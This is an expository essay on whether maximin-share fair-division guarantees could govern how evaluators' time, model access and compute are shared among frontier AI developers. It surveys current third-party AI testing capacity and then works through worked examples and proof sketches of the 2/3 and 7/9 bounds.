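# Dividing audit slots among AI developers: does the 2/3 maximin-share guarantee apply?

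## What is being divided: evaluators' time, access to models and compute

Fair division, a field between economics and computer science, studies how to share things among parties who value them differently. Money can be split equally, but two heirs can't each get half of a house that must stay whole. For indivisible things, theorists have looked for weaker standards that can always be met, or nearly met. A much-studied one is the maximin share, which is the most a party could be sure of getting if she sorted everything into as many piles as there are parties and then received the pile she likes least. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) reports that in some cases no division gives everyone her full maximin share, but that under certain conditions it is always possible to give everyone at least two thirds of it. Later work has raised the two thirds to 7/9.

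The testing of advanced AI models looks like a natural place to use such a guarantee, because there is not enough testing to go round. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let outside organisations test some of their models for dangerous abilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They add that auditing in this sense does not exist yet, but the word "audit" can also refer to the looser outside testing that does. Somebody has to decide whose model gets a block of an evaluator's time (an audit slot), which evaluators may query or inspect a model (evaluation access), and who gets how much computing power for a given period (a compute quota).

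Nobody appears to have proposed maximin shares for any of these decisions. Research on the theory is active, and *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (2026) draws on work about items that nobody wants, parties with unequal claims and several kinds of preference, but this work concerns abstract items. Writers on AI audits argue mostly about independence, access and money, and much less about how to split a fixed stock of auditors' time. There is therefore no existing scheme to judge, and the open question is whether audit practice meets the theorem's conditions.

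### How little testing there is

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per card, and the same few organisations recur from one developer to the next. Some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The mapping can only include what evaluators and funders disclose, and Brundage and colleagues point out that system cards sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed. There may well be more outside testing than the cards show, but nearly 190 outside evaluations would have to be missing for their number to equal that of internal ones.

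The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can carry out rigorous, secure assessments suited to their purpose.

Governments have limited capacity to evaluate AI models. In the United States, the job falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gave its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could no longer see how it spent its time. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials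 to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Some people think being closer to the President could bring the centre more money.

The European Union has stronger legal powers but also few staff. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate the most advanced models and request access to them. Developers who do not comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The responsible unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

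Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). Researchers often share a single endpoint, the address through which a program sends questions to a model, and soon reach its usage cap. Bigger tests also use so much compute that good security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

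These accounts come from some testers, and Axios gives no figures for how common each problem is, but they fit with other evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also describes "razor-thin" turnaround times, along with shortages of money, capacity and information, and concludes that the companies control the terms. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem "downstream" of the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

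If Chan is right, much of the shortage has little to do with the number of evaluators. Even a team with no other work gets only a few days with a model if the developer hands it over a few days before launch.

### A developer who finds no evaluator

European rules come closest to requiring outside testing. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. Signing the code is optional, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers can comply by another route. Providers that sign accept the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires them to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons.

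The chapter excuses a developer that ends up without an evaluator if it started searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. In the Model Report, which it files with the AI Office around the time of launch, it must justify how it met the conditions for the exception. The chapter also excuses a developer whose model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process.

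The terms are fairly loose. The public call is only an example of an early search. The exception covers a developer that fails to "appoint" an evaluator, which is broader than failing to find one, so a developer whose candidates were all fully booked would seem to qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers, paraphrases the exception similarly, as applying when a developer cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The appendix does not limit how often a developer may use the exception or specify how heavily the developer must weigh the added uncertainty. A developer that gets no audit slots can therefore still launch, provided it can defend its search and its judgement of the risk.

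The same chapter contains enough numbers for a rough estimate of demand. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a team can complete about twelve in a working year of 250 days. In a statement accompanying the European Commission text, the chairs of the drafting group said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. Each provider might need two rounds a year, since its most capable models generally require an updated report every six months. If each round covers the four risks that the chapter specifies (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and a separate specialist team evaluates each risk, demand would be 40 to 120 slots a year, enough to keep roughly three to ten teams fully booked.

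This estimate is crude because it ignores repeat tests and exempt models. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models could pass the legal threshold within a few years unless the Commission changes it. Still, the total is smaller than one might expect from the complaints, which suggests that timing matters at least as much as volume. A pre-release slot is useful only between the day the model is ready for testing and its release on the market, so competing developers may well want the same few teams in the same few weeks.

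### Three separate divisions

Evaluators' time, access to models and compute are three different things to divide. Different parties hold them and different parties want them, so they are not a single shortage with a single remedy.

Evaluators and developers both currently have a say in how evaluators' time is divided. AISI, the British government's testing institute, chose which systems to examine in its first year and favoured those likely to match or surpass the state of the art. Developers take more of the initiative with private evaluators. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they bring in assessors at the times and depths they think most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues found that the details are in one-off confidential contracts. The theorem assumes a known set of items and someone with the authority to assign them, but no one seems to pool all evaluators'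 free weeks and allocate them centrally. The closest real cases would be a single evaluator planning its own calendar, or a regulator that had booked several evaluators in advance.

Developers control access to their models, and evaluators want it. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access ordinary users had, while a select few got early or privileged access. The level of access also varies. An evaluator may get the public version, a version with most of its safeguards removed, or the model's written-out reasoning as well. For models already on the market, the European Commission text obliges signatories to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access and to publish criteria for choosing among applicants, but it does not define an adequate number. Under the American arrangement, developers may give the government access to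 certain models up to 30 days before "trusted partners". There are no public criteria for who counts as a partner, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, disagreements over publishing findings are already putting the independence of that work at risk.

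Compute can be allocated to evaluators or to developers' models. A developer may grant testers a budget for running its model, and under the European chapter that budget must be large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. A funder might divide a compute grant among evaluators. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how much of it to use on each developer's model. The shared endpoint in the Axios story is a borderline case between access and compute, because every tester already has permission to use the model but the endpoint runs out of capacity.

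Confusing these resources leads to the wrong remedies. The complaint about having days instead of weeks concerns how early developers open their models, not a shortage of evaluators' time. Even a perfectly fair division of METR's time among developers would not lengthen the access period. METR supplies evaluation time but is one of the claimants for model access, so a rule that treats developers fairly may do nothing for evaluators.

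### The vocabulary and the premises

*Randomized and Deterministic Maximin-share Approximations for Fractionally Subadditive Valuations* (2023) uses the standard setting, in which *m* indivisible items are divided among *n* agents. An agent is a party with a claim to some of the items, here usually a developer and sometimes an evaluator. An item, such as three weeks in March with a biosecurity team, goes whole to one agent. An agent's bundle is the set of items it receives, which may be empty.

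A valuation is a rule that gives a number for every bundle the agent might receive. It is additive if the number for a bundle is always the sum of the numbers for the items in it. In symbols, for a bundle *S*,

v(S) = the sum of v(g) over all items g in S.

Suppose a developer values the March slot with the biosecurity team at 6 and a May slot with a cybersecurity team at 4. If its valuation is additive, the two together are worth 10. The valuation is not additive if the pair is worth only 7, perhaps because the May test would largely repeat the March test, or 13, perhaps because the May team could build on what the March team found. Additive valuations are also much simpler to describe. Ten slots can form 1,024 different bundles, counting the empty one, but a developer with additive values can specify the value of every bundle with ten numbers.

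To apply the two-thirds guarantee to audit slots, model access or compute, one has to assume the following.

- Values are additive, so that a second slot is worth as much to a developer who already has one as to a developer who has none.
- Any item can go to any agent, in any combination. Conflicts of interest are an obvious threat to this. Evaluators have themselves proposed minimum operating conditions that include recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).
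- Agents want the items, or at least do not mind getting them.
- Each agent cares only about her own bundle. A test of one developer's model neither helps nor harms another developer, and any benefit to the public stays out of the calculation.
- All agents have equal claims, whatever the size of the company or the danger of its models.
- The values that agents report are their true values.
- The items are indivisible. This is plausible for three weeks with a particular team and much less so for computing power.

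If additivity fails in certain mild ways, for example because each further slot adds less value than the one before, it is still possible to guarantee each agent a smaller fraction of its maximin share. *Randomized and Deterministic Maximin-share Approximations for Fractionally Subadditive Valuations* lists several classes of valuation broader than additive for which theorists have proved such a guarantee. If an agent reports false values, the two-thirds guarantee applies only to the maximin share calculated from those values.

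## The maximin share, and when it says nothing

A developer's maximin share, the most it can be sure of if it sorts the slots into bundles and gets the worst one, depends on only two things: its own values for the slots and the number of developers. In symbols, for an agent with valuation v and *n* agents in all,

MMS = max over all partitions (B₁, …, Bₙ) of min{ v(B₁), …, v(Bₙ) }.

For each way of splitting the items, the formula takes the value of the bundle worth least to the agent. The maximin share is the highest of these values.

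*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) introduced the maximin share for dividing seats in popular courses among students who may not pay each other for them, a problem quite like this one. The idea comes from divide-and-choose, in which one person cuts a cake in two and the other picks a piece. An earlier draft (Budish, 2008) described the maximin share as what an agent could secure as the divider if all the choosers were out to harm him. Bouveret and Lemaître (2014), in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Using a Scale of Criteria*, call the same game "I cut, I choose last".

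An agent might feel entitled to her maximin share. If all the others had her values, some division would give everyone at least that much, so there is no reason to give her less. But no rule could promise her more based on her own values alone. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* that if all agents had similar values, at least one of them would get a bundle worth no more than her maximin share.

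### Three developers and twelve slots

Suppose an evaluator has twelve slots to give out, and three developers, A, B and C, want them. Their values are additive.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
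| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 30 |

Each developer can split the slots into three bundles that it values equally:

- A can use {1, 3, 7, 11}, {2, 4, 8, 12} and {5, 6, 9, 10}. The values are 4+3+2+1, the same again, and 3+3+2+2.
- B can use {1, 2, 6}, {3, 4, 7, 8} and {5, 9, 10, 11, 12}. The values are 5+3+2, 3+3+2+2 and 3+2+2+2+1.
- C can use any three bundles of four slots.

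Every bundle is worth 10 to the developer that made it. Three bundles with a total value of 30 can't all be worth more than 10, so each developer's maximin share is exactly 10.

In this case the evaluator can satisfy everyone. It could give slots 2, 3, 4 and 7 to A, slots 1, 5, 6 and 8 to B, and the last four to C. A and B then each get a value of 12, and C gets 10. This is easy because C doesn't mind taking the slots that A and B want least.

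Bouveret and Lemaître prove that finding a maximin share is NP-complete even for two agents, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast as the number of items grows. This hardly matters for an evaluator's calendar, because a computer can try all 3¹², or 531,441, ways to put twelve slots into three labelled bundles.

### How it differs from other standards of fairness

In the example, each developer's maximin share equals its *proportional share*, which is the value of all the slots divided by the number of developers, because each developer can split the slots into bundles of equal value. Otherwise the maximin share is lower, since the worst bundle in a split is never worth more than the average. If slot 12 became unavailable, C's proportional share would be 27.5 ÷ 3, or about 9.2, but C's best split of the other eleven would be four, four and three. Its maximin share would therefore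 be three slots, worth 7.5. Three developers with C's values could not all get 9.2, because each would need three and two-thirds slots.

Other standards compare one agent's bundle with another's. A division is envy-free if no agent would rather have someone else's bundle. *Envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1) is a weaker standard that allows an agent to envy another if removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that when values are additive, agents can always achieve EF1 by taking turns, each picking the item she likes best among those left.

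A division can meet EF1 and still leave a developer short of its maximin share. Suppose A gets slots 7 to 10, B gets 1, 3, 5 and 11, and C gets 2, 4, 6 and 12. A values its own bundle at 8 and each of the others at 11. A would value B's bundle at only 7 without slot 1, and C's at only 7 without slot 2. B and C envy nobody, so the division meets EF1, but A's bundle is worth 2 less than its maximin share.

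The opposite can happen too. Suppose A gets slots 1, 2 and 7, B gets slots 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and C gets the last four. All three now have at least 10, but A values B's bundle at 14, and at 11 without its best slot, so A's envy is too great for EF1. *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2018) proves that giving all agents their full maximin shares guarantees nothing about how far the division is from EF1.

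The maximin share has a practical advantage over EF1 here, because a developer can check whether it received its maximin share using only the list of slots, the number of developers and its own bundle. To check for envy, it would have to know what its competitors received, and contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly confidential.

The maximin share is also easy to confuse with the aim of making the worst-off agent as well off as possible. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) warn in *Fair Enough* that computer systems researchers call this aim "max-min fairness". Max-min fairness is a rule for choosing a division, whereas the maximin share is a threshold that many divisions may meet. In the example, the rule would favour a division such as slots 2, 3, 6 and 7 for A, slots 1, 4 and 5 for B, and the other five for C. The values are 12, 11 and 12.5 respectively, and no division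 has a lowest value above 11.

This rule also requires values on a common scale, as Bouveret and Lemaître note, while the maximin share does not. Suppose C multiplied all its numbers by ten, so that each slot was worth 25. Its maximin share would rise to 100, which is still four slots. A rule that raises the lowest value would leave C with just one slot, because that slot would be worth more to C than any value A and B could both reach. There is no obvious unit for comparing what a test is worth to two companies, so this is a fairly strong reason to prefer the maximin share.

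### Too few slots, or identical ones

Suppose there are four slots and six developers. If a developer sorts the four slots into six bundles, at least two bundles are empty, so the worst bundle is worth nothing and every developer's maximin share is zero. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *$(1-\varepsilon)$-MMS Allocations* that every division then satisfies the guarantee. The evaluator could give all four slots to one developer, and everyone would still receive at least their full maximin share. A better approximation guarantee wouldn't help, because any fraction of zero is zero.

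EF1 does better here because, if each of the six developers wants every slot, it rules out giving two slots to one developer while another has none. So four developers get one slot each. EF1 does not determine which four, and the usual remedy is a lottery.

A maximin share can also be zero when there are plenty of slots, if the developer can use fewer slots than there are developers. Suppose ten developers compete for forty slots spread evenly through the year, and each can use only the slots in the six weeks before its one launch. Four or five slots fall in that window. However the developer divides the forty slots into ten bundles, at least five bundles will contain no slot it can use, so its maximin share is zero. The standard would therefore permit the evaluator to give any developer nothing, even though there are four slots per developer. If developers put some small value on tests after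 release, their shares would no longer be zero, but they could still be far below the value of one well-timed test.

When there are exactly as many slots as developers, a developer's maximin share is the value of the slot it likes least. In Budish's example, two agents divide a diamond and a rock. The agent who gets the rock has received his full maximin share, and Budish concedes that the standard is "somewhat pessimistic".

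The standard is more demanding when there are more items to divide. In another of his examples, two students want seats in four courses and may take two each. One of them values the courses at 52, 40, 5 and 3. Her most even split pairs the best course with the worst, so her maximin share is the value of the other pair, 40 + 5 = 45. If the other student chose both his courses first and took the two good ones, she would be left with 8, which the maximin share rules out. An evaluator could easily break the standard in the same way by letting its favourite client book all the slots it wanted first.

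Identical slots are the other easy case. If a developer values all the slots equally, its maximin share is the number of slots divided by the number of developers, rounded down. With fourteen slots and four developers, each developer's share is three slots. The evaluator can always meet these shares in full, here by giving each developer three slots and handing out the remaining two as it likes. This holds even if one developer values a slot more than another does, as long as each values all the slots equally.

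However, because the maximin share is rounded down, a very unequal division can still satisfy it. With eleven slots and six developers, every maximin share is one slot. The evaluator could give six slots to one developer and one to each of the others, and every developer would have its full maximin share. EF1 would require the evaluator to give each developer one or two slots.

### When the partitions clash

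Two developers can always both get their full maximin shares, even if they value every slot differently. One splits the slots into two bundles, making the bundle it values less worth as much as possible to it, and the other picks the bundle it prefers. The developer that split the slots gets at least its maximin share from either bundle. The one that picked gets at least half of the total value as it sees it, and its maximin share can't be more than half. Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021), in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations*, extend the argument to larger groups in which all agents but one have the same values. The agent with different values picks first, and any remaining bundle gives each of the others at least its maximin share.

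Three developers with three different sets of values may not be so lucky. Each can find a good partition for itself, but the evaluator can carry out only one division. Several groups of researchers searched by computer for a case in which someone must lose out and found none, before Kurokawa and colleagues constructed one by hand. Feige and colleagues later found a smaller case with a bigger loss. It has nine items, which can stand for slots here:

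| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row developer | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Column developer | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Third developer | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

The nine slots are arranged in a three-by-three square and numbered row by row, with 1, 2 and 3 along the top. The row developer values each row at 40, and the column developer values each column at 40. The third developer values each of the bundles {2, 4}, {3, 5, 7} and {1, 6, 8, 9} at 40. Each developer therefore values all the slots at 120 in total and can split them into three bundles worth 40 each, so every maximin share is 40.

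If the evaluator divides the slots by rows, the other two developers both value the rows at 39, 39 and 42, so both need the bottom row to reach their maximin shares. If it divides them by columns, the row developer and the third developer both need the right-hand column for the same reason. If it uses the third developer's partition, the row and column developers both need {2, 4}. In each case, only one of the two developers can have the bundle, and the other gets 39.

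No other partition works either. If each slot is counted at the highest value that any of the three developers puts on it, the total is 122. For every developer to get at least 40, each bundle must be worth at least 40 on this count, so none can be worth more than 42. The only possible bundle of two slots is {2, 4}, at 42. The other two bundles must then be worth exactly 40 each, which happens only in the third developer's partition. If no bundle has two slots, all three must have three. Slot 9 can then go only with 7 and 8 or with 3 and 6. Either way its bundle is worth 42, which again leaves exactly 40 for each of the others. Slot 4 must then go with 5 and 6 or with 1 and 7, and these choices give the rows and the columns again. Since all the values are whole numbers, some developer gets at most 39, or 39/40 of her maximin share.

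This clash occurs only with very particular numbers. Feige and colleagues prove that full shares are always possible when there are at most five more items than agents, so with three developers the clash requires at least nine slots. They also show that with nine slots and whole-number values, it can't occur if each developer's values add up to 119 or less. An evaluator that asked three developers to each spread 100 whole points over nine slots could therefore always give all of them their full shares. A developer is also unlikely to be able to judge a test's value to within one part in forty.

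Larger cases can be somewhat worse. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* gives an example with four agents and eleven items in which, however the items are divided, someone gets at most 20/21 of their maximin share. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues and, independently, Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, proved that the unavoidable loss shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. But that result is for sufficiently large numbers of agents, so an evaluator with five or fifteen developers can't assume it applies.

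## The 2/3 guarantee: how it is proved and what has replaced it

With three or more developers, full maximin shares are sometimes out of reach, so it matters how large a fraction of its share every developer can count on. Procaccia and Wang gave the first substantial answer in 2014 and published a fuller version with Kurokawa in 2018. They proved that if all values are additive and no item has a negative value, some division gives every agent at least two-thirds of her maximin share. In symbols, if Aᵢ is the bundle that agent *i* receives,

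vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ 2/3 · MMSᵢ for every agent *i*.

This holds for any number of agents and items, however much the agents disagree about what the items are worth.

Kurokawa and colleagues prove a guarantee slightly stronger than 2/3, namely 2k/(3k − 1), where k is the largest odd number that does not exceed the number of agents. This fraction is 3/4 for three or four agents and 5/7 for five or six, and it falls towards 2/3 as the number of agents grows.

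Several groups have since found simpler proofs. The proof below mostly follows Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki's *Approximating Maximin Share Allocations* (2019). It opens with the same step as *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* and uses one rule in the form given by Akrami, Garg and colleagues in *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* (2023).

### Half a share is easy

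Suppose an evaluator only wants to give every developer half of its maximin share. It can first scale each developer's values so that this share equals 1, because scaling doesn't affect which allocations meet that goal.

If some developer values a single slot at 1/2 or more, the evaluator gives it that slot and the developer leaves. The evaluator repeats this until no remaining slot is worth 1/2 or more to any developer still waiting. It then puts slots into a bag one at a time, in any order, until a waiting developer values the bag at 1/2 or more. That developer leaves with the bag, and the evaluator starts another.

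The slots can't run out too soon. Just before the last slot went in, the bag was worth less than 1/2 to everyone waiting, and the last slot was worth less than 1/2 by itself. The bag is therefore worth less than 1 to each developer that stays behind. But a developer that can split the slots into *n* bundles worth at least 1 each must value all of them together at *n* or more. Each bag that leaves costs it less than 1, so what remains is always worth at least 1 per developer still waiting. (The single slots do no harm either, for a reason that comes up below.)

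With 2/3 as the target, bag filling still works if every slot is worth less than 1/3, because adding one slot to a bag worth less than 2/3 cannot bring it above 1. A slot worth 2/3 or more can go to a developer on its own. Slots worth between 1/3 and 2/3 are harder to handle, because one is not enough to satisfy a developer but can take a bag well past the target if it is added last. For example, if a slot worth 0.6 is added to a bag worth 0.6, a developer still waiting loses slots worth 1.2 when someone else takes the bag. The proof avoids this by putting at most one such slot in each bag and adding it first.

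### The proof for two-thirds

The evaluator first pretends that all developers rank the slots in the same order. It sorts each developer's values from highest to lowest and assigns them to imaginary slots, so that imaginary slot *j* is worth as much to each developer as that developer's *j*th favourite real slot. Every maximin share stays the same, because with additive values a share depends only on the developer's list of values.

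The evaluator can convert a good division of the imaginary slots into a division of the real ones by letting the developers take turns. Whoever holds imaginary slot 1 picks first, whoever holds slot 2 picks second, and so on. At turn *j*, only *j* − 1 real slots are gone, so at least one of the picker's *j* favourites remains, and the picker can take a slot worth at least as much to it as imaginary slot *j*. Each developer's real slots are therefore worth at least as much to it in total as its imaginary ones.

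This step uses additivity twice, once to keep the shares unchanged and once to add up the picks. It also means that developers who agree on the ranking are the hardest case, so proving the theorem for them is enough.

Next the evaluator sets aside any developer whose share is zero, since it is owed nothing, and scales every other share to 1, as before. From here on, *n* is the number of developers still waiting for slots. The slots keep their common ranking but are renumbered from 1 whenever slots are removed.

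The evaluator looks at slot 1. If a waiting developer values it at 2/3 or more, that developer takes it and leaves. The remaining developers' shares do not fall. Each of them could originally split the slots into *n* bundles worth at least 1. It can now spread what is left of the bundle that contained slot 1 over the other bundles, which gives *n* − 1 bundles worth at least 1 for the *n* − 1 developers who remain. This argument requires only that an extra slot never lowers the value of a bundle, so it works without additivity.

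If nobody values slot 1 that highly, the evaluator looks at slots *n* and *n* + 1 together. If some developer values the pair at 2/3 or more, that developer takes both and leaves. Again the others' shares do not fall. Each remaining developer starts with the *n* bundles it would make. Because there are only *n* bundles, two of the top *n* + 1 slots must be in the same one. The developer can swap those two with slots *n* and *n* + 1, which are the least valuable of the group. Any other bundle affected by the swap gets a slot at least as good as the one it lost. The pair is now in a single bundle, which the developer can break up as before.

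The exchange relies on additivity. Replacing a slot with a better one is sure to improve a bundle only if each slot's value does not depend on the rest of the bundle. Taken alone, a cybersecurity test might be worth more than a biosecurity test, but a developer that already has another cybersecurity test might value the biosecurity test more.

The evaluator repeats these two rules until neither applies. Every waiting developer then values slot 1 at less than 2/3, and slots *n* and *n* + 1 together at less than 2/3. Slot *n* + 1 is worth at most half of that pair, so it and each slot below it are worth less than 1/3 to every waiting developer. Only the top *n* slots, one for each waiting developer, can be worth 1/3 or more.

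The evaluator sets out *n* bags and puts one of the top *n* slots in each. It takes one bag and adds lower slots one at a time until some waiting developer values the bag at 2/3 or more, then gives the bag to that developer. If several developers qualify, any of them may receive it. Before the last addition, the bag was worth less than 2/3 to everyone waiting, and the last slot raised its value by less than 1/3. Every bag given out is therefore worth less than 1 to each developer still waiting.

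The lower slots are always enough to finish all the bags. When the bag filling starts, every waiting developer values the remaining slots at *n* or more, since it can divide them into *n* bundles each worth at least 1. Suppose *r* developers are still waiting after some bags have been claimed. Each of the *n* − *r* claimed bags was worth less than 1 to every waiting developer, so what is left is worth at least *r* to each of them. If the lower slots ran out before anyone wanted the current bag, everything left would be in *r* bags, each worth less than 2/3 to every waiting developer. The total would then be less than 2*r*/3, which contradicts its being at least *r*. So someone always claims the current bag, and every developer eventually gets one. The evaluator can give any remaining slots to whomever it likes.

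The claim that the slots are worth at least *n* in total is perhaps the most fragile use of additivity. A developer that has no use for more than one test might make *n* bundles worth 1 each and still value all of them together at only 1. The first bag to leave could then take everything the developer wanted. If slots are worth more together than apart, the total is still at least *n*, but the limit on a bag's value can fail, because a last slot worth less than 1/3 alone could add much more than that to the bag. Kurokawa and colleagues state that their guarantee does not carry over to broader classes of valuation in either direction.

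The version by Garg and colleagues scales each developer's values so that they total *n*, instead of scaling the maximin share to 1, and rescales them each time a developer leaves in the early stages. Each developer's maximin share is then at most 1, so a bundle worth 2/3 is enough, and the evaluator never has to calculate a maximin share.

### The procedure on twelve slots

In the earlier example with twelve slots, developers A, B and C all have a share of 10, so each needs a bundle worth at least 6⅔. The slots are already in order for all three, because nobody's values rise from one slot to the next. Slot 1 is worth 4 to A, 5 to B and 2.5 to C, so nobody takes it alone. With three developers, the pair to test is slots 3 and 4, which is worth 6 to A, 6 to B and 5 to C, so nobody takes that either.

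The evaluator starts three bags with slots 1, 2 and 3 and adds the others in order. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it gets this result:

| Slots in the bag | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 2, 5, 6 | (has left) | 8 | 7.5 | B |
| 3, 7, 8 | (has left) | (has left) | 7.5 | C |

When a developer takes a bag, that bag is worth less than 10 to each developer still waiting. After A leaves, the remaining slots are worth 22 to B and 25 to C, more than the 20 that two developers need. Slots 9 to 12 are left over. If the evaluator gives slots 9 and 10 to A, slot 11 to B and slot 12 to C, the three developers end up with slots worth 11, 10 and 10 to them, so each has its full share.

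Now suppose A's preferences are reversed, so that it values slots 12 and 11 at 4, slot 10 at 3, and so on down to slot 1 at 1. A's sorted list of values is unchanged, so the imaginary division is too. The developers pick in the order A, B, C, A, B, B, C, C, A, A, B, C. A picks slots 12 and 11 on its first two turns and two slots worth 3 each later, for a total of 14. B can get slot 1, its favorite, and two slots worth 3 each, and finishes with 13. C still gets four slots worth 10 in total. A and B do better than before because they no longer want the same slots.

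The pair rule isn't used here, but it is used in the nine-slot case where not every developer can get a full share. Each full share in that case is 40, and two-thirds of that is about 26.7. The row developer takes slots 8 and 2, which rank third and fourth and are together worth 35. With two developers left, the column developer takes slots 3 and 7, which now rank second and third and are also together worth 35. The third developer can take the other five slots, worth 49. Everyone therefore gets at least 7/8 of a full share, well above the guaranteed two-thirds.

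### From 2/3 to 7/9

Garg and colleagues explain why the same method does not extend to 3/4. For that target, the difficult slots are those worth between 1/4 and 3/4, and a developer may need two or three of them. If the evaluator starts each bag with only one, it may run out of small slots before it has finished the bags. If it starts each with two, some bags may already be worth more than 1 to a developer still waiting for a bag.

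Ghodsi and colleagues reached 3/4 in 2018 with a long and complicated proof. Akrami and colleagues later found a short one, which adds two rules for giving away slots before any bag filling. A developer may receive the slots ranked 2*n* − 1, 2*n* and 2*n* + 1, or those ranked 1 and 2*n* + 1, if it values that set at 3/4 or more. Each bag then starts with one better slot and one worse slot, pairing slot 1 with slot 2*n*, slot 2 with slot 2*n* − 1, and so on.

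Some of these bags may start out worth more than 1 to a waiting developer. But Akrami and colleagues show that such a developer must value slot 1 at more than 2/3. Since slots 1 and 2*n* + 1 together are worth less than 3/4 to it, it must value slot 2*n* + 1 and each slot below it at less than 1/12. The bags that start out worth less than 3/4 to it therefore stay below 5/6, which helps to offset the bags worth more than 1.

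They also raise the guarantee to 3/4 plus the smaller of 1/36 and 3/(16*n* − 4), where *n* is the number of agents. For up to seven agents, the smaller term is 1/36, which makes the guarantee exactly 7/9. The 7/9 guarantee has therefore been proved for groups of up to seven developers since 2023, and for groups of every size since 2025.

The extra amount shrank towards zero as the group grew. In 2024 Akrami and Garg found the first improvement on 3/4 that did not depend on the number of agents, but it was only 3/3836, less than a thousandth. In October 2025 Heidari and colleagues raised the guarantee to 10/13, or about 0.769. Earlier proofs tested slots at fixed ranks, but their proof lets the lowest slot in a giveaway rank as low as possible, so that better slots stay available. When several developers qualify for the same bundle, their procedure can also assign it provisionally and choose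 the final recipient later.

In November 2025, Huang and Zhou (2025) proved a 7/9 guarantee for any number of agents, which is the current record. The latest version of their paper is titled *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*. The obstacle was that a bundle given to one developer may be worth well over 1 to another, who may then be unable to split what remains into enough bundles worth 1.

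Huang and Zhou solve this problem by tracking an imaginary set of bundles for each waiting developer, with as many bundles as there are developers left. They ensure that the best imaginary slot is never worth more than the best real slot still available, and likewise for the second best and so on down the list. Some of the imaginary bundles may be worth less than 1, so they track the shortfall and show how exchanges with the other bundles can make up for it. The imaginary bundles are used only in the proof, so the evaluator never has to construct them.

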